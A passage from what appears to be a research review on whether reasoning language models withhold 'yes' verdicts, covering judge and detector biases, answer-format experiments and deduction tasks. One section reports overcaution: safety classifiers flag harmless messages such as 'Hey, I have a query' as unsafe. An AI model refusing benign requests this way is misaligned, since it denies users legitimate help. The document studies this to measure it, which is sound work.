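Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most trusting and the most accurate of the four models, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been the most suspicious model in the earlier pairs. Markowitz and Levine did not compare answers with and without reasoning, so their results do not show whether reasoning changes the yes-rate. But the results make the gaps between paired models harder to interpret, because a gap of 30 points may reflect only the rule of thumb that each model uses when a text contains little evidence.

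### Switching the reasoning off in one model

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) avoided the problem of mismatched pairs by running each model with and without reasoning. In one task, hallucination detection, the model received a question, a passage and an answer, and had to label the answer "PASS" if the passage supported it and "FAIL" if it did not. In the other, the model had to label users' messages and chatbots' replies "Safe" or "Unsafe".

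The researchers tested five ordinary models, prompted to explain themselves before giving a verdict, three reasoning models, and a few models with extra training for one of the tasks. To keep the reasoning models from reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section, so the model could only give its verdict. Both with and without reasoning, they recorded the probability of each label, which gave every item a score between 0 and 1.

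A "positive" here is a hallucination or an unsafe text, rather than a correct answer, because that is what the detector looks for. A false positive is a false rejection, in which the model flags a faithful answer as hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the model catches. An answer is "faithful" if the passage supports it, even if the passage is false.

All three reasoning models detected hallucinations more accurately when they reasoned. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, improved from 81.4% to 85.8%. But a detector that interrupts users has to keep false alarms rare, so Chegini and colleagues also raised the threshold for "FAIL" until each model wrongly flagged at most 1% of the faithful answers. At that setting, QwQ-32B caught 51.8% of the hallucinations without reasoning and only 39.2% with it. A smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 51.3%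 to 35.0%, while the third model, K2-Think, hardly changed, going from 54.4% to 53.3%.

Very confident mistakes account for the loss. On a set with 500 faithful answers, a 1% limit on false alarms allows five. If the model gives a dozen faithful answers a 99.9% probability of being hallucinated, the threshold must exceed 99.9%, and every real hallucination with a lower score is missed. Wrong verdicts more often had middling scores without reasoning, so a high threshold removed them, but with reasoning the scores clustered near 0 and 1 whether the verdict was right or wrong.

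Chegini and colleagues tracked how this confidence builds up by cutting the reasoning off after each token (a word or part of a word) and asking for a verdict. In one case, a user had requested a script for a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools, which is a safe request. The model, Llama-3-8B, began with a 9% probability of "Unsafe". This fell to 0% while the model wrote that the video might be educational, jumped to 37% right after the word "However", and reached 99% by the end of a passage about people who might fall for scams.

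Another message said only "Hey, I have a query". The probability of "Unsafe" rose from 0% to 99% as the model wrote that the message was too vague to judge and might lead up to a harmful request. "Can't tell" would have been the sensible answer, but the prompt offered only two labels, and the lack of information led the model to favor "Unsafe".

### Whether the rising curves show a lean towards "no"

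Averaged over many items, the curves climb in much the same way, but the averages include only false positives, the items that the model wrongly flagged in the end, so every curve has to finish above 50%. If reasoning lowered the probability of "Unsafe" for a safe text, the text usually received the right verdict and was left out of the average. The averages therefore cannot show that reasoning pushes models towards "no".

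A fair test has to include every item, and the paper's appendix makes one possible. It gives the number of verdicts that changed in each direction for two ordinary models. Counting "PASS" and "Safe" as yes, these numbers yield the following rates without and with reasoning:

| Task and model | Yes-rate | Correct items rejected | Incorrect items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3-8B | 81.8% → 63.6% | 2.8% → 14.7% | 65.1% → 40.1% |
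| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 51.4% → 54.8% | 20.9% → 16.2% | 21.6% → 23.5% |
| Safety, Llama-3-8B | 64.7% → 76.1% | 12.9% → 5.3% | 30.5% → 47.7% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-14B | 55.8% → 64.8% | 20.8% → 11.3% | 20.1% → 28.3% |

Reasoning raised the yes-rate in three of the four cases. The safety results for Llama-3-8B matter most, because it is one of the models whose averaged curves climb towards "Unsafe". Reasoning added 63 false alarms and removed 705, so the total fell from 1,095 to 453. The rising curves cover the 453 that remained. Over the whole set, the model became more willing to call texts safe, including many unsafe ones.

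On hallucination detection, the same model moved the other way and became stricter with reasoning. The share of hallucinated answers it passed fell from nearly two thirds to 40%, but it also rejected five times as many faithful answers. Its d′ fell from about 1.5 to 1.3, and its c rose from about −1.1 to −0.4, which is still a bias towards yes. The rise in accuracy, from 67.2% to 73.1%, therefore came from a less lenient criterion and not from a better ability to tell the answers apart.

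These are ordinary models that reason when asked to. For QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, Chegini and colleagues report both error rates, but only with reasoning on. On hallucination detection, it rejected 10.3% of the faithful answers and accepted 17.8% of the hallucinated ones. This gives a c of about −0.2, a slight lean towards saying yes.

That average combines opposite tendencies on PubMedQA and HaluEval, although QwQ-32B had the same instructions and used reasoning on both. On PubMedQA, which contains questions about biomedical research, the model was strict, rejecting 27.6% of the faithful answers and accepting only 5.0% of the hallucinated ones. On HaluEval, which supplies most of the items, it was lenient, rejecting 5.9% of the faithful answers and accepting 21.9% of the hallucinated ones.

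A simple remedy for the trouble with strict thresholds is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two probabilities. For QwQ-32B on hallucination detection, the average caught 58.0% of the hallucinations at the 1% limit, more than either run alone, and kept the higher accuracy (86.0%). This is likely because a confident mistake in one run is often less confident in the other. Averaging requires access to the label probabilities, and it doesn't always give the best result. On the safety task, Qwen2.5-32B caught 33.0% of the unsafe texts with the average and 36.1% without reasoning.

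Changes to the prompt had mixed results. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall at the 1% limit on a set of chatbot messages rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. On another safety set, having Llama-3-8B list reasons for both verdicts before choosing one raised recall only from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% when the model did not reason. Arguing for only one verdict is therefore unlikely to fully explain the confident mistakes.

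### Factual questions with an assumption built in

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, come closest to the everyday case of asking a chatbot whether a claim is true. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five questions. In the mildest, the user asks whether the model can verify the claim, for example that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. The wording of the others increasingly presupposes that the claim is true, up to a demand for a report confirming it. A judge model classified the tested models' free-form replies as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Neutral replies included both abstentions and non-committal answers.

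With reasoning on, the models gave fewer neutral replies. This made them less accurate on claims that the datasets label "mixed", for which a neutral reply is correct. Averaged over all five kinds of question, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave neutral replies to 18.5% of the mixed claims without reasoning and 5.0% with it, while GPT-OSS 20B dropped from 25.7% to 7.9%. Two Qwen3 models were exceptions, but their shares rose only from 5% to 7%.

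The mildest question is the one that matters for the yes-rate, since it puts no pressure on the model to agree. These are the results for that question, without and with reasoning (for GPT-5 Mini, with minimal and medium reasoning):

| Model | Agreed with true claims | Disagreed with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 46.8% → 63.8% | 72.7% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.7% → 57.5% | 74.7% → 80.0% |
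| Qwen3 32B | 70.6% → 66.9% | 73.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.6% → 68.6% | 79.2% → 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.6% → 74.3% | 79.7% → 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4% → 80.3% | 82.9% → 84.0% |

Both Qwen3 models confirmed fewer true claims when they reasoned. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B agreed with 5.2 points fewer of the true claims and disagreed with 5.3 points more of the false ones, while its overall accuracy barely changed (68.0% and 68.2%). This pattern would appear if reasoning made the model stricter about agreeing but no better at telling true claims from false ones. It is the clearest case in these studies of reasoning making a model less likely to confirm true statements of fact. The tables do not show whether the models denied the true claims they no longer confirmed or gave neutral replies.

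Reasoning had no such drawback in the other four models, and it raised agreement with true claims by 10 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17 in GPT-OSS 20B. The gain in GPT-OSS may be partly artificial. OpenAI trained it to reason before every answer, and Sathyanathan and colleagues suppressed this with an empty reasoning section, much as Chegini and colleagues did with QwQ-32B. If the model performs worse because it is not used to answering this way, the benefit of reasoning will look larger than it is.

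The table also shows that the models leaned away from yes both with and without reasoning. In both conditions, every model was right about more of the false claims than of the true ones. A model can't have accepted more false claims than it failed to reject, so c must have been positive in all twelve cases. For Qwen3 8B, c was at least 0.3 with reasoning and at least 0.2 without it, but for GPT-OSS 20B it was at least 0.2 with reasoning and at least 0.3 without it.

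Some of this caution is probably justified. Most of the claims come from a game in which players tried to write statements that would fool others, and a model that doesn't know whether such a claim is true should not confirm it. The judge model that sorted the replies also introduced some error. It agreed well with human annotators overall but was least reliable on neutral replies. Still, the tendency to avoid confirming claims appears in six models from three companies, with and without reasoning, so reasoning cannot be its only source.

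The reluctance to say that a statement is correct disappeared when the user demanded a report confirming it. Given such demands, Qwen3 8B without reasoning agreed with 89.0% of the true claims and disagreed with only 36.5% of the false ones. Reasoning helped it disagree with more of the false claims (55.2%), though it also agreed with fewer of the true ones (81.5%). Even with reasoning on, the models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims.

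Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the models supported a user's false claim after reasoning. In 57% of these, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, so doubt in the chain of thought does not necessarily lead to a cautious verdict.

### Abstaining after longer thought

Zhao, Hooi and Ng varied how long models thought before answering factual questions, rather than switching reasoning on or off, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). Some models made fewer false statements after thinking longer, mainly because they abstained more often rather than because they recalled more facts. Longer thinking encouraged other models to guess at questions they had previously left unanswered, and many of the guesses were wrong.

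The first group of models suggests that reasoning could lower the yes-rate without producing any wrong "no" answers. A model that grows more doubtful as it reasons may decline to confirm a claim it would have accepted immediately. This is an inference, because these models had to supply answers rather than judge them.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests models on questions that can't be answered from the information given, so the right response is to say so. Reasoning models were less likely to abstain on these questions, which is consistent with the shrinking share of neutral replies that Sathyanathan and colleagues found. But a benchmark of unanswerable questions can't detect a model that abstains when it could answer, which is the fault that would keep it from saying that a true statement is correct.

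### Direction and commitment

Reasoning lowered the yes-rate in some comparisons and raised it in others. The rate was lower with reasoning for the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs on hotel reviews, for Llama-3-8B on hallucinations and for Qwen3 on true claims. It was higher for DeepSeek R1 on the reviews and for Llama-3-8B on safety. Differences between companies cannot explain all of this variation, because the yes-rate of Llama-3-8B fell on one task and rose on another. Reasoning also does not always move a model towards a neutral criterion. It did for Llama-3-8B on hallucinations, but on safety it strengthened the model's existing lean towards yes.

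The studies agree more about whether reasoning makes models commit to an answer. In most of the models, reasoning reduced neutral replies, pushed the label probabilities towards 0 and 1, or made abstention rarer. The main exception is the models that abstained more after longer reasoning. A reasoning model that avoids saying a statement is correct is therefore more likely to answer with a confident "no" than to stay neutral or abstain. This is still a conjecture for factual verdicts, because two of the tasks allowed no third answer and the study that did allow one shows the share of neutral answers only in a chart.

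The affirmative answer also differed between tasks. It was "truthful" for the reviews, "PASS" or "Safe" for the detectors, and agreement in free text for the factual claims. None of these comparisons can distinguish reluctance to accept a statement from a preference for a particular word, or show whether chain-of-thought prompting affects a preference for the word "no" itself. That requires keeping the question and the model fixed while changing the available answers.

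## Experiments that change the answer options

Suppose a model rejects a correct statement when it must answer "Yes" or "No", but accepts it when it must choose between a sentence that asserts the fact and one that denies it. The model's information and the meaning of the options are the same in both cases, so at least part of the rejection must come from the answer format. If the model instead picks the denial as often as it answered "No", the format does not explain the rejection. The model may have incorrect information about the fact, or it may tend to reject statements in any format.

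Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly on ordinary models or on reasoning models with the reasoning switched off.

### A score for the effect of the yes/no format

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) report the most detailed experiment on factual questions. They asked each question in both yes/no and multiple-choice form, with two multiple-choice options that spelled out what yes and no would mean. For the Toyota question from the first section, the yes/no version might be "Did Toyota first come to the United States in 1957?", and the options might be "Toyota first came to the United States in 1957" and "Toyota did not first come to the United States in 1957".

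For each format, they calculated how much better a model did when the right answer was no:

Δ = accuracy on "no" items − accuracy on "yes" items

The negative bias score compares the two formats:

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ in yes/no format − Δ in multiple-choice format)

The imaginary judge from the first section accepts 60% of correct items and rejects 96% of incorrect ones, so its Δ in the yes/no format is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. If it accepts 80% of correct items and rejects 88% of incorrect ones when given multiple-choice options, its Δ in that format is 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08. Its negative bias score is then ½ × (0.36 − 0.08) = 0.14.

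If the set contains equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items and the model always gives a verdict, the score is the amount by which the yes-rate falls when the model has to answer yes or no. The imaginary judge's yes-rate falls by 14 points, from 46% with the multiple-choice options to 32% without them.

The score leaves out any lean that both formats share, so a model that rejects too many correct statements in both can score zero. A model can also get a positive score without leaning towards "no". On HotpotQA questions whose answers it had learned, Llama-3.1-8B was almost balanced in the yes/no format, with a Δ of 0.013. In the multiple-choice format its Δ was −0.455, a strong lean towards the option that meant yes. The resulting score of 0.23 counts as negative bias, although almost all of the imbalance was in the multiple-choice format.

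### Questions the model cannot answer

Song and colleagues suspected that models default to "no" when they don't know the answer. To test this, they sorted the questions for each model into those it knew, those it was wrong about and those it did not know.

Three of the seven datasets (StrategyQA, BoolQ and PubMedQA) consisted of yes/no questions. For each question, the model reasoned step by step and then chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". It did this with the options in three different orders, and the researchers kept only the questions for which it chose the same option every time. The other four datasets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and TriviaQA) have short answers, such as a name. The model answered these questions freely or wrote "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o compared its answer with the reference answer. GPT-4o then turned each question into a yes/no question,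 using either the right answer or an invented wrong one.

The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o. None of them is a reasoning model. These are their negative bias scores, averaged over the seven datasets:

| Model | Knew the answer | Was wrong about it | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
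| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Song and colleagues report a positive score in 85.7%, or 24, of the 28 combinations of model and dataset for questions the models did not know. Their table shows 23, and four of the five exceptions are Mistral's. The score was also positive in 22 of the 28 combinations for questions the models knew, so lack of knowledge mainly changes the size of the effect.

This difference can be large. If "yes" and "no" items count equally, Qwen2.5-7B's yes-rate on questions it did not know was about 37% in the multiple-choice format and about 9% in the yes/no format. A model might reason that an unfamiliar claim is probably wrong because most specific claims a person could make up are false, but it would apply that rule in both formats, so the subtraction would remove its effect.

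Some combinations are small. For Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, only 32 StrategyQA questions counted as unknown. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-4o is far larger than Mistral-7B and had the higher score.

In a further test, the models saw the original question followed by "(A) Yes (B) No". Except with Mistral, this small change usually reduced the lean towards "no" and improved the overall accuracy score. The options had the same content as before, so having to write the word "No" seems to be part of the problem. (One proposed cause is the attention that models pay to that word in the instructions.)

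### Context, "I don't know" and step-by-step reasoning

Song and colleagues then made three changes to the prompt. They supplied a passage containing the answer, allowed the reply "Unanswerable", or told the model to reason step by step. The average scores for questions the models did not know were as follows:

| Model | Plain prompt | With passage | With "Unanswerable" | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
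| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The passage had a large effect on the three models that leaned towards "no", as it should if missing knowledge is the trigger.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score in three of the four models, and Song and colleagues conclude that it amplifies negative bias. The yes/no answers support this conclusion for GPT-4o and Mistral, but not for Qwen. Reasoning made the yes/no answers lean further towards "no" in GPT-4o, where Δ rose from 0.27 to 0.42, and in Mistral, where it rose from 0.06 to 0.33. In Qwen, Δ in the yes/no format fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79. Qwen's score rose because reasoning removed the lean from its multiple-choice answers (from 0.26 to −0.03) but left most of it in its yes/no answers.

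Reasoning can turn a correct yes into a no, as one of GPT-4o's mistakes shows. Without reasoning, GPT-4o correctly answered that the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned, it correctly named the author as Matt Cohen, but wrote that it knew of no widely available information that he had studied there. It then answered no, treating its lack of information as evidence against the claim.

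The option to reply "Unanswerable" reduced the score in every model except Mistral, mostly by turning "no" answers into abstentions rather than by making the models say "yes" more often. On questions outside Qwen's knowledge where the correct answer was "yes", 94% of its "no" answers became "Unanswerable", as did 30% of its correct "yes" answers. On questions within its knowledge, 60% of its correct "no" answers also became abstentions.

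### When an extra option causes the abstention

Adding a third option can also lead a model to withhold a verdict it could have reached. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, later revised to cover newer models) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave some premises and a conclusion to label "True" or "False". Half of the conclusions were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was never the right answer.

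When the researchers added "Unknown" to the options, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, a set of artificial deduction problems, from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

When Ling and colleagues replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the share of problems on which the models chose the extra option changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's output included the explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Changing the option's position or relabelling the three options A, B and C also made little difference.

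Ling and colleagues argue that these abstentions do not reflect real ignorance, because the models got about 66% of the same problems right once the "Unknown" option was removed. But with two options left, a model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would score 67%. The models may therefore have been unable to solve many of these problems, and they did choose "Unknown" much more often on other problems where it was the right answer. Still, on this estimate they could have solved about a third of the problems on which they abstained. The figures do not separate true conclusions from false ones, so they cannot show whether the models avoided "true" more than "false". The problems also tested deduction, and a model may treat a missing proof differently from a missing fact.

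Song and colleagues' results support adding an "I don't know" option, which helps to show whether a model's "no" was really doubt. However, adding the option also changes the model's behaviour.

### Ratings instead of yes or no

A rating scale removes the forced yes-or-no choice. In Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, five ordinary models acted as survey respondents and judged 210 value statements, such as that abortion should be legal. When the models rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings were above the midpoint. When they had to answer yes or no, they supported 60.7% of the statements.

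The drop did not depend on the word "No". Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the digits were swapped. The two-way choice itself seems to have made the models more negative. But the researchers chose the midpoint as the threshold for support, and a respondent who gives a statement 6 out of 10 might reasonably decline to support it outright. The gap may therefore partly reflect how much agreement the models required before choosing support.

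In a second task, with 213 news headlines, both the choice and the word "No" affected the models' judgments. On a six-point scale, the models rated 39.9% of the headlines as positive. The share fell to 24.6% with the arbitrary labels K and L, whose meanings the researchers swapped in half of the trials. It was 23.2% when the question was "Is this headline positive?" and 59.3% when it was "Is this headline negative?", because the models often answered "No", which then counted as positive. Consistent answers would have given the same share for both questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models favoured both negative judgments and the word "No".

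Whether a respondent supports a policy has no factually correct answer, and the models were imitating people with given profiles. The size of these shifts is therefore weak evidence about factual verdicts, but the experiment does show why changing only the labels is not enough. Using K and L as labels removed the effect of the word itself but not the tendency towards negative judgments.

### Turning the question round

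A more direct way to detect a preference for a word is to reverse the question, so that "no" means what "yes" meant before. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) did this with legal texts in English, German and Polish. Acquiescence is the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question suggests. Five ordinary models first chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and then answered several yes/no versions, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

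All five models answered the 3,394 English items more negatively when a yes/no question replaced the named options. GPT-4o chose the second named option ("void" in this example) 1,265 times, but rejected the first option 2,145 times with the yes/no question. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The printed counts do not support this for the question "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to that question with the number of times the model had chosen the second option. The right comparison is with the first option, because answering "no" means choosing it. All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen the first option.

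The total number of "no" answers across the two questions supports the same conclusion. A judge that treats "agree" and "disagree" as opposites would give exactly one "no" for each text, or 3,394 in total. GPT-4o gave close to that, at 3,453. The other four models gave between 2,374 and 2,712, so they said "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both. All five models rejected the statement more often under either wording than with the named options, which looks more like reluctance to accept the statement than preference for a word. Part of the difference may be due to option order, because the neutral question always listed the options in the same order and models often favour an option because of its position.

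*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with factual verdicts and includes reasoning models. The researchers prompted 14 judge models to reason before judging 1,000 answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model judged every answer twice, once when asked whether the answer was truthful and once when asked whether it was not truthful.

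The reasoning models rarely contradicted themselves by giving the same reply to both questions. GPT-5 did so for 5.6% of the answers, GPT-5-mini for 6.1% and o4-mini for 8.6%, compared with 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across this and three other tasks, OpenAI's models answered "yes" less often than the average judge, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, while the Llama models did so slightly more often.

The contradiction rate limits how much a preference for the word "no" could have affected the results. If all of o4-mini's contradictions were a "no" to both questions, and the preference affected both wordings equally, it would have lowered the share of answers that o4-mini called truthful by half of the 8.6% contradiction rate, or about 4 points. The preference therefore cannot explain a large loss of affirmative verdicts in these three models on this test. The limit may be higher on obscure facts, since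 TruthfulQA is old and well known, and Song and colleagues found the strongest format effects where knowledge was missing.

Some models lean towards "yes" instead. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions with words like "probably" and "might" followed from a premise, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They subtracted accuracy on questions where "no" was right from accuracy on questions where "yes" was right, so a positive number means a lean towards "yes". The result was −0.32 for gpt-oss-120b and −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7, but +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +0.73 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), which tests world knowledge instead of logic, also reports that bias is common among 16 open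 models but varies widely between them.

### Word, position and verdict

When a model answers "No", it is choosing a word, a position in the list of options and a verdict. Reversing the question separates the word from the verdict but doesn't separate the other possible causes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these factors independently in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The items were twenty moral dilemmas, most of them about doing some harm for a greater good, so the results concern whether models approve of an action, not whether they judge a statement to be true.

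Each dilemma came with both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", and with either "yes" or "no" printed first. Let d be the probability that the model endorses an action when "yes" endorses it, minus the probability when "no" endorses it. A model without a format bias has a d of zero, and one that always answers "no" has a d of −1. Comparing the two printed orders gives

word effect = ½ × (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)

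position effect = ½ × (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a d of −0.91 with "yes" first, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. Printing "no" first would have reduced the bias only to −0.49.

In another test, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and varied which letter stood for which verdict. This exposed a different bias, which the paper calls verdict attachment. A model with this bias tends to affirm whatever the question proposes, whichever label means yes. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had a d of only −0.08 in the yes/no test and would have seemed unbiased, yet its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest of any model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. So some of the newest models lean towards affirming rather than withholding a yes, and the usual reversed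 question doesn't detect this.

Reasoning changed these biases without eliminating them. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's d towards zero by 0.70, a much better result than chain-of-thought prompting gave in the older models that Song and colleagues tested. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.22 at the highest setting, but GPT-5.4-mini's d rose from +0.01 to +0.19 and then fell to +0.11 as reasoning effort increased. Models often wrote no reasoning at the low setting, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 96.5% of its low-effort trials, so a comparison of "low" with "off" may compare two conditions without reasoning.

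A model can still have a cautious threshold for agreeing after its preference for the word "No" is accounted for. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3, so a neutral model's threshold for endorsing the tool should be about zero. They estimated each model's threshold with the normal question and with reversed ones such as "Is using the tool a mistake?". A preference for "No" raises the threshold on the normal question and lowers it by the same amount on the reversed ones, so the average of the two is the threshold without that preference.

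The word explained nearly all the caution in 4 of the 16 models tested this way: three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B. The latter is apparently the same ordinary model that accepted most arithmetic answers when Tu and colleagues had it reply "certain" or "uncertain". The other twelve still said yes too rarely. Nearly all of the models answered without reasoning, and deciding whether to use a tool differs from deciding whether a statement is true. Still, the result suggests that word choice does not explain every case of reluctance to say yes.

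### What a tester can do

The cheapest precaution is to ask each question both ways and in both orders, and to average the verdicts. The yes-rates of the two wordings also give a measure of the bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses this one for questions about whether an action was wrong or acceptable:

β = share of "yes" to one wording + share of "yes" to the opposite wording − 1

If a judge says "yes" to 40% of answers when asked whether they are correct, and to 48% when asked whether they are incorrect, β is −0.12. Using only the first wording leaves half of this bias in the result, and averaging the two wordings raises the estimated yes-rate from 40% to 46%. The calculation assumes that the bias shifts both wordings by the same amount. If one wording already gets "yes" 0% or 100% of the time, the bias cannot push it any further, and averaging removes only part of the bias.

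The reversed wording must also be a true opposite. Hasan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so many of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. Asking whether a statement is "incorrect" is clearer, but even perfect balancing is unlikely to remove the verdict attachment that Huang found.

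Options that spell out their content avoid words like "correct". Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, point out that a yes/no question can never be neutral, because it has to name one of the possible answers. They use a multiple-choice question about the same facts as the neutral reference. But such options have biases of their own. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, leans strongly towards the affirmative one, and the tester still has to vary their order. They can also make the task easier, because a judge that sees both "1957" and "1958" only has to decide which is more likely, while one that sees only "1957" has to decide whether it is right.

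Asking for a probability lets the tester set the threshold afterwards and see whether a rejected statement fell just below it. This doesn't guarantee unbiased judgments. Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns only a probability and so can't favor one answer word over another, and it was cautious too. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning tends to push probabilities to the extremes, and moving the threshold helps little if correct statements have received probabilities near zero. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) propose a simple correction for models that expose the probabilities of their answer words, and test it on 12 open models with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The bias differs so much between models and wordings that a tester would have to estimate any such correction separately for each combination.

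Finally, researchers could let the model answer in its own words and have a second model extract the verdict. In Huang's experiment, 97.5% of such answers contained a clear decision, and two judge models from different companies never extracted opposite decisions from the same answer. But the dilemmas in that experiment offered only two courses of action. Answers about facts can also end in "partly true", and the people and the model sorting Grok's replies disagreed most about that verdict.

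## What the written reasoning shows before a model withholds a yes

Changing the answer options can show how much of a rejection comes from the format, but not what the model objected to. To find that out, researchers read the chain of thought, or trace. Some traces reject a correct answer because of an objection that is simply false, such as a complaint that a fact is missing when the prompt contains it. Many others are full of doubt and still end in a confident answer, so doubt in a trace is a poor guide to the verdict. (Whether the written reasons actually produce the verdict is a separate question, which takes different experiments.)

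### A small proof and a false gap

Logic puzzles are useful for finding false objections because a computer can check each objection. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on programs in Prolog, a programming language built from facts and if-then rules. Each program came with a query, and the only allowed answers were 1 if the program proved the query and 0 if it did not.

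One small program in the paper, written out as a company policy, has four rules:

1. An employee may access a system if the system is approved for the employee and the employee is trained.
2. A system is approved for an employee if the system is authorized and the employee is verified.
3. An employee is verified if they have passed a background check.
4. An employee has passed a background check if their identity is confirmed.

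The facts are that the payroll system and the HR portal are authorized, that Alice is trained, and that her identity is confirmed. The query is whether Alice may access the HR portal.

A proof works backwards from the query. Rule 1 requires that the portal be approved for Alice and that she be trained, and her training is a fact in the program. Rule 2 requires an authorized portal, which is also a fact in the program, and a verified Alice. Under rule 3, a background check is enough for verification, and under rule 4, a confirmed identity is enough for the background check. The confirmed identity is the last fact in the program, so every condition is met and the answer is 1. The longest chain uses four rules, so the problem has depth 4.

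In an invented example of a faulty trace, the model applies rules 1 to 3 correctly and then writes, "The program lists no background check for Alice, so she is not verified, and the answer is 0." (The model whose trace the paper prints solved the same problem correctly.) The program indeed lists no background check, but one follows from rule 4. The model wrongly concludes that the fact is missing because it treats something the program doesn't state as something it doesn't imply. One such error is enough to make it reject a provable query.

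Each unprovable query has one real gap in its proof. To make these queries, the researchers copied the facts needed for the proof, swapped in other objects, and changed one fact so that the proof failed. In the policy example, they might add that Bob is trained and that Carol's identity is confirmed, and then ask whether Bob may access payroll. The right answer is 0, because nothing confirms Bob's identity. A model that answered 0 but gave as its reason that Bob is untrained would have the right answer for a false reason.

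### Longer proofs, more rejections

There were 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable query, making 200 queries per depth and 2,400 in total. The median program length grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22, well within the length the models accept. An ordinary Prolog interpreter needs half a second for the largest programs.

All eight models did well on short proofs. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not that was true, and by depths 16 to 18 the great majority of their answers were rejections. GPT-5.5 also leaned toward "unprovable", but less, and was still right 67% of the time at depth 20. The two Qwen3.5 models often gave neither a yes nor a rejection because they used up their token allowance before answering, even at depth 10, where the median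 program has only about 2,500 tokens.

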